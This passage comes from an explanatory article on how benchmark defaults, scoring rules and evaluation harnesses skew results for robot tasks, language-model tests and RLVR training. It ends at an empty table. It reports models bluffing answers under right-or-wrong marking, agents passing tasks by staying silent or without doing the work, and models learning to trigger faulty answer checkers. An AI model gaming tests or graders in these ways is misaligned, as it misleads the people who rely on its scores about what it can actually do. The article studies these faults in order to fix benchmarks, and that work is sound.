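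According to the Farama Foundation, all releases since version 1 in 2016 had used the same robot models. If the unequal friction between the feet was already present then, it lasted about eight years, during which hundreds of papers used these robots. The fault does not invalidate comparisons between algorithms tested on the same version, because the robots had the same friction in each test. But the friction differs between versions 4 and 5, so scores from one are not directly comparable with scores from the other.

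### Similar faults in other tasks

An upgrade to the physics engine also affected Pusher, a task in which a robot arm pushes an object to a target. After bug fixes in MuJoCo 3, users discovered that the task's settings made the object lighter than air. The problem had not appeared in older versions of the engine. The developers stopped version 4 of the task from running with MuJoCo 3 and corrected the object's density in version 5.

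A fault in AntMaze removed the reward for reaching the goal. In this task, a simulated robot called Ant has to find its way through a maze. AntMaze comes from D4RL, a collection of tasks and recorded behaviour for training agents without further trial and error, and the Farama Foundation released its own version in January 2023. Users could let an episode continue after the robot reached the goal, and the environment would then move the goal somewhere else. But it moved the goal before calculating the reward, so it measured the robot's distance from the new goal and gave no reward for reaching the old one.

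The Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* report that with this option on, the reward was zero for the whole episode, even if the robot reached the goal. The fault was easy to mistake for a difficult task, because an agent that never finds the goal in a maze also gets no reward. The developers corrected the fault in September 2023, after about eight months, and gave the task a new version number.

In FrankaKitchen, a D4RL task, a robot arm operates kitchen appliances. The January 2023 release used a different model of the robot, offered a second way to control it, and added two tasks with stove burners. Users found the controls confusing, and the differences made it harder to recreate the D4RL recordings. In May 2023, the developers restored the original robot, controls and tasks but kept the name FrankaKitchen-v1. For results from that year, readers cannot tell from the version label alone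 which robot the agent controlled.

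## Scoring rules in language-model and agent benchmarks

A language-model test has no falls or survival bonuses, but it still comes with a rule that turns behaviour into a number. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Suppose a model has probability $p$ of answering a question correctly. If it answers, its expected score is

$$p\cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p,$$

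and if it abstains, its score is 0. Guessing therefore pays whenever the model has any chance of being right. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being someone's birthday, which under this rule is still worth more than admitting ignorance.

A penalty for wrong answers removes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, answering has an expected value of

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

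which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t$ = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average by answering. A model that is 70% sure loses 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 points, so it does better to abstain.

The table gives expected scores for three imaginary models on 100 questions with four options each. Two of the models know 60 of the answers.

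| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1/3 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the 60 it knows, abstains on 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Answers the 60 it knows, guesses on 40 | 70 | 60 | −20 |
| Never answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model that guesses appears more knowledgeable than one that abstains when uncertain. On four-option questions worth a point each, a penalty of 1/3 for each wrong answer cancels the expected gain from blind guessing. With a penalty of 3, the guessing model scores lower than a model that never answers, much as weak agents in the Atari game Tennis scored lower than an agent that never served.

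### From guessing to hallucination

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that right-or-wrong marking helps explain why models keep stating plausible falsehoods, or hallucinating. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They compare models to students who bluff in exams. Students later learn outside school the value of admitting doubt, but developers still judge models mainly by exams.

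*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes that the main benchmarks overwhelmingly penalise uncertainty. It names eight widely cited ones that give no credit for expressing it: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, Omni-MATH, IFEval, SWE-bench, MATH, BBH and HLE. These cover general knowledge, science, mathematics, instruction following and software repair, so a developer could test a model in all these areas without ever rewarding it for abstaining.

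Separate tests for hallucination already exist. Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more will help, because a model that does well on them by abstaining still loses points on all the other benchmarks. They want the established benchmarks to score answers differently.

The arithmetic proves that the incentive exists, but not that it causes models to hallucinate. As Krueger and colleagues pointed out, a learner may not pursue an incentive even when one exists. The marking would affect behaviour only if developers trained models on such marks or used them to choose between models. Training one model with the penalty and another without it would be a more direct test. Kalai and colleagues also show that some errors arise earlier, when a model first learns from a large body of text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays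 wrong. Marking could then explain why later training fails to replace those errors with "I don't know".

A penalty also works only if the model can estimate how likely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' answers and internal activity could be used to estimate their accuracy, which suggests that this is at least partly possible. The choice of $t$ is harder to settle because a threshold of 0.75 might be too strict for suggesting a film and too lenient for suggesting a dose of medicine. A benchmark that fixed one value would therefore create another default.

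### How an evaluation harness changes a score

An evaluation harness is the software that presents a test to a language model and scores the answers. It controls how the question is laid out, whether worked examples are included and what counts as the model's answer. Two harnesses can therefore give the same model different scores on the same questions.

Many harnesses use likelihood scoring for multiple-choice questions. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the harness can compare the probabilities of the options without having the model generate an answer. Suppose the correct option is B, and the model gives a probability of 0.2 to "B", 0.1 each to "A", "C" and "D", and 0.3 to the word "The". A harness that compares only the four letters marks the model correct, while one that takes the most likely continuation gets "The" and marks it wrong.

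A harness can also compare the probabilities of the options' full text, which favours short options. If the correct option has five words and the model gives each word a probability of 0.7, the option's probability is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. A wrong one-word option with a probability of 0.2 scores higher. Averaging the log-probabilities over the number of words would reverse the result.

These choices caused a public dispute in 2023 over MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Meta's LLaMA-65B scored about 64% with the test's original code but about 49% on Hugging Face's popular leaderboard. The original code compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, while the leaderboard's code compared the probabilities of whole answers. The two also formatted the questions differently. LLaMA-65B scored higher than another model, Falcon-40B, with the original code but lower on the leaderboard.

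When a model writes its answer in full, the harness has to find the answer in the text. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe how this goes wrong in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. A harness that requires an exact match rejects correct answers that are worded differently. One that looks for the right words anywhere in the response can miss a "not" in front of them, or accept a response that lists every possibility. They cite earlier research in which unstated assumptions about answer format lowered measured performance by 5.3%. They also found that faulty text matching raised scores by 5.2% in WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on websites.

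### The same model at 70% and 100%

Results on ARC-AGI-3 show that harnesses still make a large difference. This benchmark from ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, consists of simple two-dimensional games with no instructions. It scores a model by how few actions it needs compared with people.

In July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identified two settings in the official harness that affected the result. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction,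 in which the model continues from a summary of what came before. With these changes, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standardised approach, without company-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. Like other shared defaults, this one may still suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning. The company had an obvious interest in a higher score, but it already used the two settings in its products.

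When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it with both the adapted and the standard harness. The adapted harness keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction, while the standard one carries forward only the notes the model writes. The table shows the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* for different amounts of reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
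|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The measured effect of reasoning effort depends on the harness. With the standard harness, going from low to maximum effort more than triples the score, and a little reasoning is worse than none. With the adapted harness, effort makes almost no difference, though scores this close to 100% leave little room for one.

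Constantin (2026) overstates the case in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, which attributes the result to the software. The newer model needed the adapted harness to reach 99.9%, but its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only 38.3% with the same two settings, on public games that seem to have been easier for it than the official ones.

The gap remained in November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted harness and 70.3% with the standard one, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first at 81.2%. In ARC Prize's overall list of results, however, GPT-6.2 leads Fable 5.2 by 100% to 97.72%. GPT-6.2's figure comes from the adapted harness, and Fable 5.2's presumably does too, since it is far above the model's standard score. Which of the two models scores higher on these games therefore depends on the harness.

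The same list can also exaggerate progress over time. OpenAI's score rises from 7.78% in July to 99.95% in September, but the July score came from the standard harness and the September score from the adapted one. On the standard harness, the score rose from about 8% to 63%.

ARC Prize now reports both results with labels and treats them as separate measurements. The standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the adapted one measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. Someone choosing a model for a product will usually care more about the adapted result if the product will use the same features.

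### When silence counts as success

In agent benchmarks, a model uses tools over many steps to produce a result, such as a changed database or a repaired program, which the harness then scores. Zhu and colleagues reviewed 17 widely used agent benchmarks and examined ten of these in detail.

One of the ten was τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests under a company's rules. The airline section includes some requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The correct outcome is an unchanged booking, so the benchmark also counted it as a success if the agent never replied. Zhu and colleagues ran a null agent that returned only empty responses. It succeeded on 38% of the tasks, while an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o had resolved 35%.

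The GPT-4o agent may have handled many requests well, since it could have earned its 35% on different tasks from those an inactive agent passes. But the total alone doesn't show that it was any better at customer service than an agent that ignores every customer. Right-or-wrong exams give no marks for declining to answer, even when a person would prefer that to a guess. τ-bench had the opposite problem, because an agent could get full marks for doing nothing while a customer waited for an explanation.

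Zhu and colleagues distinguish two ways a benchmark can fail. It lacks task validity if an agent can complete a task without the ability under test, or can't complete it despite having that ability. It lacks outcome validity if the harness misjudges whether the agent completed the task. They found that seven of the ten benchmarks had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how results are reported. The table lists some of the faults they describe, including some from earlier research.

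| Benchmark | Task | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Handle customer requests | Silence passes tasks that call for a refusal | A null agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Do paid software jobs | An agent can pass without doing the work | Scores of up to 100% with no job resolved |
| KernelBench | Write fast code for graphics processors | Tests cover too few kinds of input | Correctness overstated by 31 percentage points |
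| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real programs | Tests miss some wrong fixes | 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect |

In earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite, agents passed SWE-bench's tests without a correct fix on only 5.2% of the tasks. Even an error rate this small can change the order of the leading entries on a popular leaderboard, because their scores tend to be close.

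Some faults lower scores instead. WebArena's simulated websites limited how often an agent could make requests, which stopped agents from completing some tasks. Knowing that a benchmark has flaws is therefore not enough to tell whether its scores are too high or too low.

From these cases, best practice in software testing and their own experience of building benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues compiled the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It asks developers, for example, to:

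- clear all data left over from one task before starting the next;
- keep the correct answers where the agent can't reach them;
- fix the versions of tools, and avoid live websites that may change;
- write a program that solves each task, to prove that a solution exists;
- investigate odd results, such as agents that fail easy tasks but pass hard ones.

The checklist gives one point for each item a benchmark satisfies, regardless of how much failing that item would change scores. Zhu and colleagues therefore also ran experiments to measure the effect of the faults they found.

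Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security weaknesses in web applications, reduced the overstatement of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. Cybersecurity experts confirmed the result. Such a correction could change whether an agent is judged dangerous, as well as its ranking. CVE-Bench was still in development at the time, which made the repair easier than it would be for an established benchmark.

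### Auditing the questions

Questions and answer keys can be faulty too. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a test from questions that are easy for people but that at least one recent model had got wrong. In one, the test-taker sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The developers grouped each question with several versions that changed its details, and had four people attempt the original. The developers kept 251 groups in which at least three of the four had answered correctly, then audited the wording, answers and grading.

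The audit removed 115 of the 251 groups, or 46%, for problems such as ambiguous pictures, wrong answer keys and versions that tested something different from the original. Selecting questions that models failed probably contributed to this high rate, because a model that answers sensibly is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. Agreement among three people wasn't enough to catch all the faulty questions. The final test has 136 groups of four questions each.

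Another language model grades the answers. To check this grader, Kelly and colleagues had a second model from a different company review the answers the grader had marked wrong. The second model flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct or defensible. This is good evidence that the grader rarely rejects right answers, but the review didn't cover the answers the grader had accepted.

The grader scores the final answer. In 42 of 132 failures on simple text procedures, the model had worked out the correct result first and then written a different one. A harness that searched the whole response for the right answer could have marked those 42 as correct.

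### One try and sixteen tries

Most benchmarks report the share of questions that a model answers correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times and calculated two further scores from the same answers. If $c$ of the six answers are correct, the chance that four of them, drawn at random, are all correct is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}.$$

If a model answers a question correctly in five of six attempts, its single-try accuracy is 83%, but the chance that four attempts drawn at random from those six are all correct is only 5/15, or 33%. The strictest score multiplies these chances for the four questions in a group, which gives the chance that all 16 answers are correct. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 attempts at a group has a single-try accuracy of 96% and a strict score of 33% for that group.

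The table gives averages over the whole test for the five highest-ranked models and for two others.

| Model | One try | Same question, 4 of 4 | Whole group, 16 of 16 | At least 1 of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 100% |
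| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 98.8% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both measures, but the gaps between them were larger on the second. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the first measure and 29.4 points behind on the second. When only one of the 16 answers had to be right, even Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had a nearly perfect score.

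The scores would fall further if mistakes were independent. A model that is right 97.8% of the time would then get 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra achieved 92.4% because its mistakes cluster on certain questions. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the lost points to questions a model got wrong every time, and half to questions it got right on only some runs.

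The choice of score also affects conclusions about methods. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased the chance of getting all 16 answers right from 63.1% to 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and from 35.3% to 67.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The share of groups with at least one right answer stayed close to 100% at both levels, so a study that used this measure would have found little benefit from extra reasoning.

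Requiring a model to be right on every try reduces the incentive to guess but doesn't remove it. A model that guesses at random among four options each time has a 25% chance of being right on one try and about a 0.4% chance of being right on all four tries, which is still better than the score for abstaining. In this test, as in most others, a wrong answer scores zero whether or not the model expresses doubt. Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of the cases they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. This hedging might be useful to a reader, but Kelly and colleagues didn't check how often the models also hedged when they were right.

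The test also counts a refusal as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of its attempts, which lowered its strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Kelly and colleagues consider this fair because the questions are harmless. When they recalculated the ranking with refusals, cut-off answers and software errors counted as correct, only three pairs of neighbouring models changed places.

The appropriate score depends on how people use the model. Someone who can recognise a wrong answer and ask again may care mostly about whether the model eventually gives a correct one. A company that uses a model to process thousands of documents without checking the results needs the strict score, or something close to it.

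The strict score has no human baseline, because nobody answered the questions 16 times. On the original versions of the questions in the final test, individual people were right 90.8% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the test included only questions with at least three correct answers out of four. If a person's mistakes were independent, someone with 90.8% accuracy would give 16 correct answers in a row only about a fifth of the time.

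## Length limits and answer checkers in language-model training

Developers use right-or-wrong marking to train language models as well as to test them. The method suits questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known results. The model writes several answers to a question, the program marks each one, and training makes the answers that scored above average more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It became popular in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its R1 models.

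The presets in language-model training include the maximum answer length, the program that checks answers, the starting model, and how the code averages over answers of different lengths.

### How GRPO compares answers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a widely used algorithm for this kind of training. For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, which receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of answer $i$ measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

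$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model gets two out of eight right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

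GRPO then adjusts the model to increase the average of the following quantity over the group's answers:

$$\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big).$$

Here $L_i$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens, the fragments of text that a model writes one at a time. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio further than $\epsilon$ from 1 in a single round. The original formula also penalizes drift from the starting model, but many later users leave this penalty out.

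### A smaller penalty for long wrong answers

The factor $1/L_i$ weakens the penalty on each token of a wrong answer as the answer gets longer. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, each token receives −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. Training therefore discourages the long wrong answer only a tenth as strongly. Among right answers, training favours short ones, because the same factor gives each of their tokens a larger reward.

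Liu, Chen and colleagues pointed out this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) and found that it was older than GRPO. The standard formula for PPO, the algorithm GRPO builds on, doesn't divide by the length of the answer, but the code did in all five open-source libraries they checked for training language models with PPO. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where a model learns from blocks of text of equal length. Dividing by a constant length is harmless there, but answers in reinforcement learning vary in length.

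The bias affects how to interpret a well-known result. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer as DeepSeek trained it, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Other groups then saw the same growth with PPO, but Liu and colleagues found the length division in the code of two of these groups as well, so those two results may not independently confirm the first.

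They also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with GRPO and with a corrected version called Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant. Answers grew longer under both as rewards rose, so the bias doesn't explain all of the growth. Under GRPO, however, answers kept getting longer after rewards began rising more slowly. With Dr. GRPO, wrong answers were much shorter and accuracy was about the same.

Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. With eight answers per question, it multiplies the weight of a question with one right answer by about 1.5, relative to a question with four. The overall effect may be modest. In a simulation with 6,000 questions, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations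 on One Number* (2026) found that questions with success rates below 10% or above 90% accounted for 17.0% of GRPO's learning signal and 14.3% of Dr. GRPO's.

Other evidence on the length bias is mixed. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer answers than one trained only on right answers, as the formula would predict. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that right and wrong answers roughly balance in GRPO, so the bias matters little there but more in GSPO, a later variant. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) removed the bias, repeated its comparison of training on right and wrong answers, and reached the same conclusion.

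Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that longer answers were more often wrong across six maths benchmarks, even when the model finished well within the length limit. Harder questions may cause both the extra length and the errors.

### When the model runs out of tokens

A response ends when the model writes a stop token or reaches a length limit. If it reaches the limit first, the text usually contains no final answer, so the checker marks it wrong even if the reasoning so far was sound. This resembles the error of treating a time limit as a fall in robot tasks. In those tasks, the usual fix is to estimate the reward still to come, but GRPO doesn't compute such an estimate.

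Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, left unfinished answers out of the training update instead. They noted that punishing these answers can confuse the model about whether its reasoning was valid. They later added a gradual penalty for answers close to the limit. With a limit of 20,480 tokens, the penalty for an answer of length $L$ is zero up to 16,384 tokens and then

$$\frac{16{,}384 - L}{4{,}096},$$

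which reaches −1 at the limit. A right answer normally earns 1 in their system and a wrong one −1, so a right answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5.

The gradual penalty also counters an incentive to keep writing, which leaving out unfinished answers can create. If wrong answers are penalized but running out of tokens isn't, a model that can't solve a question does better by writing until it runs out.

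DAPO combines these changes with three others. The table shows the score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, as Yu and colleagues added each change to GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-32B and averaged scores over 32 attempts per problem.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + unfinished answers left out | 36 |
| + higher upper limit for clipping | 38 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 |
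| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + questions with all answers right or all wrong replaced | 50 |

Leaving out unfinished answers raised the score by six points. Correcting the length weighting raised it by one point and made training more stable. These gains depend on the order in which the changes were made, and the table gives only one figure for each version. The six-point gain may also depend on the token limit. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that leaving out unfinished answers helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

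### Checkers that make mistakes

A checker may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four set-ups of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct but reworded answers. One set-up also accepted whole numbers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more. Yu and colleagues avoided many formatting problems by rewriting their training questions so that every answer was an integer.

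If a checker accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, the average difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

Random errors reduce $J$ and mostly slow learning. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a maths test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training without errors. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30%, so a test on Qwen alone would have made the method look safer than it is.

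Checker errors do more damage when a model can learn to trigger them. Egashira and colleagues trained a model with a checker that also accepted any answer containing the word "python", and its accuracy on arithmetic fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the checker is a language model, the trigger can be very simple. Li and colleagues used a language-model checker that had given a passing mark to a null agent, and five of their ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

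### Gains from random rewards

A checker that decides by coin toss has $J = 0$ and should teach a model nothing about which answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with a coin-toss checker and several others. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The table shows how many percentage points it gained with each checker.

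| Reward | What earned a point | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | the right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority | the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | anything inside an answer box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. On Llama and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, rewards unrelated to correctness almost never raised the score and sometimes lowered it.

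Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping. With the usual $\epsilon$ of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never restricts its rise. Random rewards raise and lower the probability of answers equally on average, but clipping shifts the model towards what it already tends to do.

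Before training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Of the answers with code, 60.9% were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After the training, more than 90% of its answers contained code. When the training was done without clipping, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others by chance. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python, without any training, raised its score by 15 points, but the same sentence lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

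These results matter because Qwen had become the default choice for open research on RLVR. A researcher who tests a new reward only on Qwen may see a large gain that random rewards would also have produced. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods, one that rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer and one that trains on a single example. Both improved Qwen models but, with few exceptions, gave no gains on other families. Random rewards can serve as a control in such studies, much as constant rewards do in imitation learning.

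### Disputed starting scores

The size of a gain also depends on the score before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven widely shared papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models, and found that most of the papers had reported starting scores far too low. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one did under a proper evaluation.

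Qwen2.5-Math-7B is particularly sensitive to the prompt, the text that surrounds the question. The table lists starting scores on MATH-500 from three groups. The last column shows 70.8%, the score after training with random rewards, minus each starting score.

| Source and prompt | Starting score | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1 format | 0.0 | 70.8 |
| Shao and colleagues, Qwen's official prompt | 49.4 | 21.4 |
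| Liu and colleagues, Qwen's maths format | 50.6 | 20.2 |
| Liu and colleagues, four worked examples | 61.6 | 9.2 |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues, standardised test | 64.3 | 6.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, question alone | 69.0 | 1.8 |

The implied gains are rough, since the groups used different test settings and the trained model might also improve with a better prompt. But they suggest that much of the gain from random rewards could come from recovering ability that the prompt had suppressed. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post to the original paper, reports that adding irrelevant text to the prompt raised the score by 19.4 points without training. Training with correct rewards reached 78.5%, still 9.5 points above the highest starting score in the table.

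Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with three prompt formats. Before training, its average score on five benchmarks was 7.9% with the R1 format, 24.2% with Qwen's own format and 33.1% with the question alone. With suitable training questions, all three versions reached about 40%. Researchers could therefore report a gain of roughly 32, 16 or 7 points, depending on the format, for a similar final result.

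Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated published models under the same conditions, with ten random seeds for the smallest benchmarks. Several of these models were built by further training R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model already trained on R1's answers. R1-Distill-1.5B scored 28.7% on AIME 2024, while Open-RS1, whose developers had reported strong gains from reinforcement learning, scored 28.9%. Only DeepScaleR, at 37.0%, showed robust improvements across benchmarks. Prabhu worked on both this study and the review of seven papers, so the two are not fully independent.

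The re-evaluation still found some gains from reinforcement learning. Three models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, compared with 64.3% for the base model under standardised settings. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored higher, at 82.9%.

### Competing explanations for the random-reward gains

Some researchers suspect that Qwen had already seen the test questions. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised the score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, but rewards unrelated to correctness changed the score on AIME 2025 by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The 2025 questions appeared after the models' training data cutoff. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with such rewards makes Qwen retrieve stored answers.

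In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that OLMo-2 improved on newly generated problems, a gain that memorised test questions can't explain. They compared a version from the end of its main pretraining with one from slightly later, after the developers had begun adding more specialised data. They trained both versions on the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. With answers written by the earlier version, the later one gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. With answers written by the later version, the later one gained 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9.

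The best run in the first comparison went from 13.5% to 80.0%. That run accounts for about 4.2 of the average gain of 4.5 points, so the other 15 runs improved very little overall. Identifying the best run also requires the correct answers, even though training didn't use them. The second comparison is better evidence that random rewards can help more generally.

Researchers also dispute the role of clipping. According to Mao and colleagues, Chen and colleagues argued in 2025 that clipping does not explain the gains, and that more accurate models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. Mao and colleagues reply that this can't explain why two versions respond differently to identical answers and rewards.

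Shao and colleagues kept clipping as their explanation in a February 2026 revision, but added that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Their advice to test a method on several model families still applies despite the disagreement over the cause.

### What libraries ship in 2026

TRL, Hugging Face's training library, was one of the five in which Liu and colleagues found the length bias. Hugging Face now advises against GRPO's original length weighting on its *GRPO Trainer* page. TRL uses DAPO's weighting by default, which gives every token in a batch equal weight, so anyone who runs "GRPO" in TRL with the default settings no longer uses the original formula.

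The default takes over only part of DAPO, as a comparison with the paper shows.

| Setting | DAPO paper | TRL default |
|---|---|---|
| Weight per token | equal | equal |
| Division by standard deviation | yes | yes |
| Unfinished answers | left out | included |
| Longest answer, in tokens | 20,480 | 256 |
| Clipping range, down and up | 0.2 and 0.28 | 0.2 and 0.2 |
| Replacing questions with all answers right or all wrong | yes | not supported |

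Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists the settings that a user must change to reproduce DAPO. TRL lacks the feature that added eight points in the last row of DAPO's own table. It did adopt DAPO's token weighting, which added one point.

The default limit of 256 tokens is short for reasoning. Hugging Face's recipe for reproducing DeepSeek-R1 raises it to 32,768. A user who keeps the default limit and the default of including unfinished answers will train a model to finish within 256 tokens, even when a question needs more. EasyDeL, another training library, also includes unfinished answers by default.

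TRL's clipping range has no effect unless the user changes another setting. By default, the library makes only one update per batch of answers, so the model's probabilities have not yet changed when it applies the clipping range. Following the library's recipe for GSPO restores the old length weighting, although *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* found that length bias matters more in GSPO.

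DAPO has itself become a default. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO as its standard algorithm, with the same clipping values of 0.20 and 0.28. Qwen also remains a default, since the example script on TRL's GRPO page trains Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct.

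## How often published conclusions depended on defaults

Suppose a paper reports that algorithm A scores 100 on a benchmark and algorithm B scores 80, and credits A's lead to a new component. Another researcher then changes one default and reruns both algorithms. There are four possible outcomes:

- Nothing changes, and the scores are still about 100 and 80.
- The scores change but the ranking holds, for example at 60 and 50.
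- The ranking changes, for example to 60 and 70.
- The explanation changes. A still beats B, but so does a version of A without the new component.

Researchers cannot detect the last outcome by rerunning only A and B, because every score in the original paper may be correct. They also need a control, such as an agent given a constant reward.

The table sorts 17 known cases by outcome.

| Outcome | What researchers changed | Result |
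|---|---|---|
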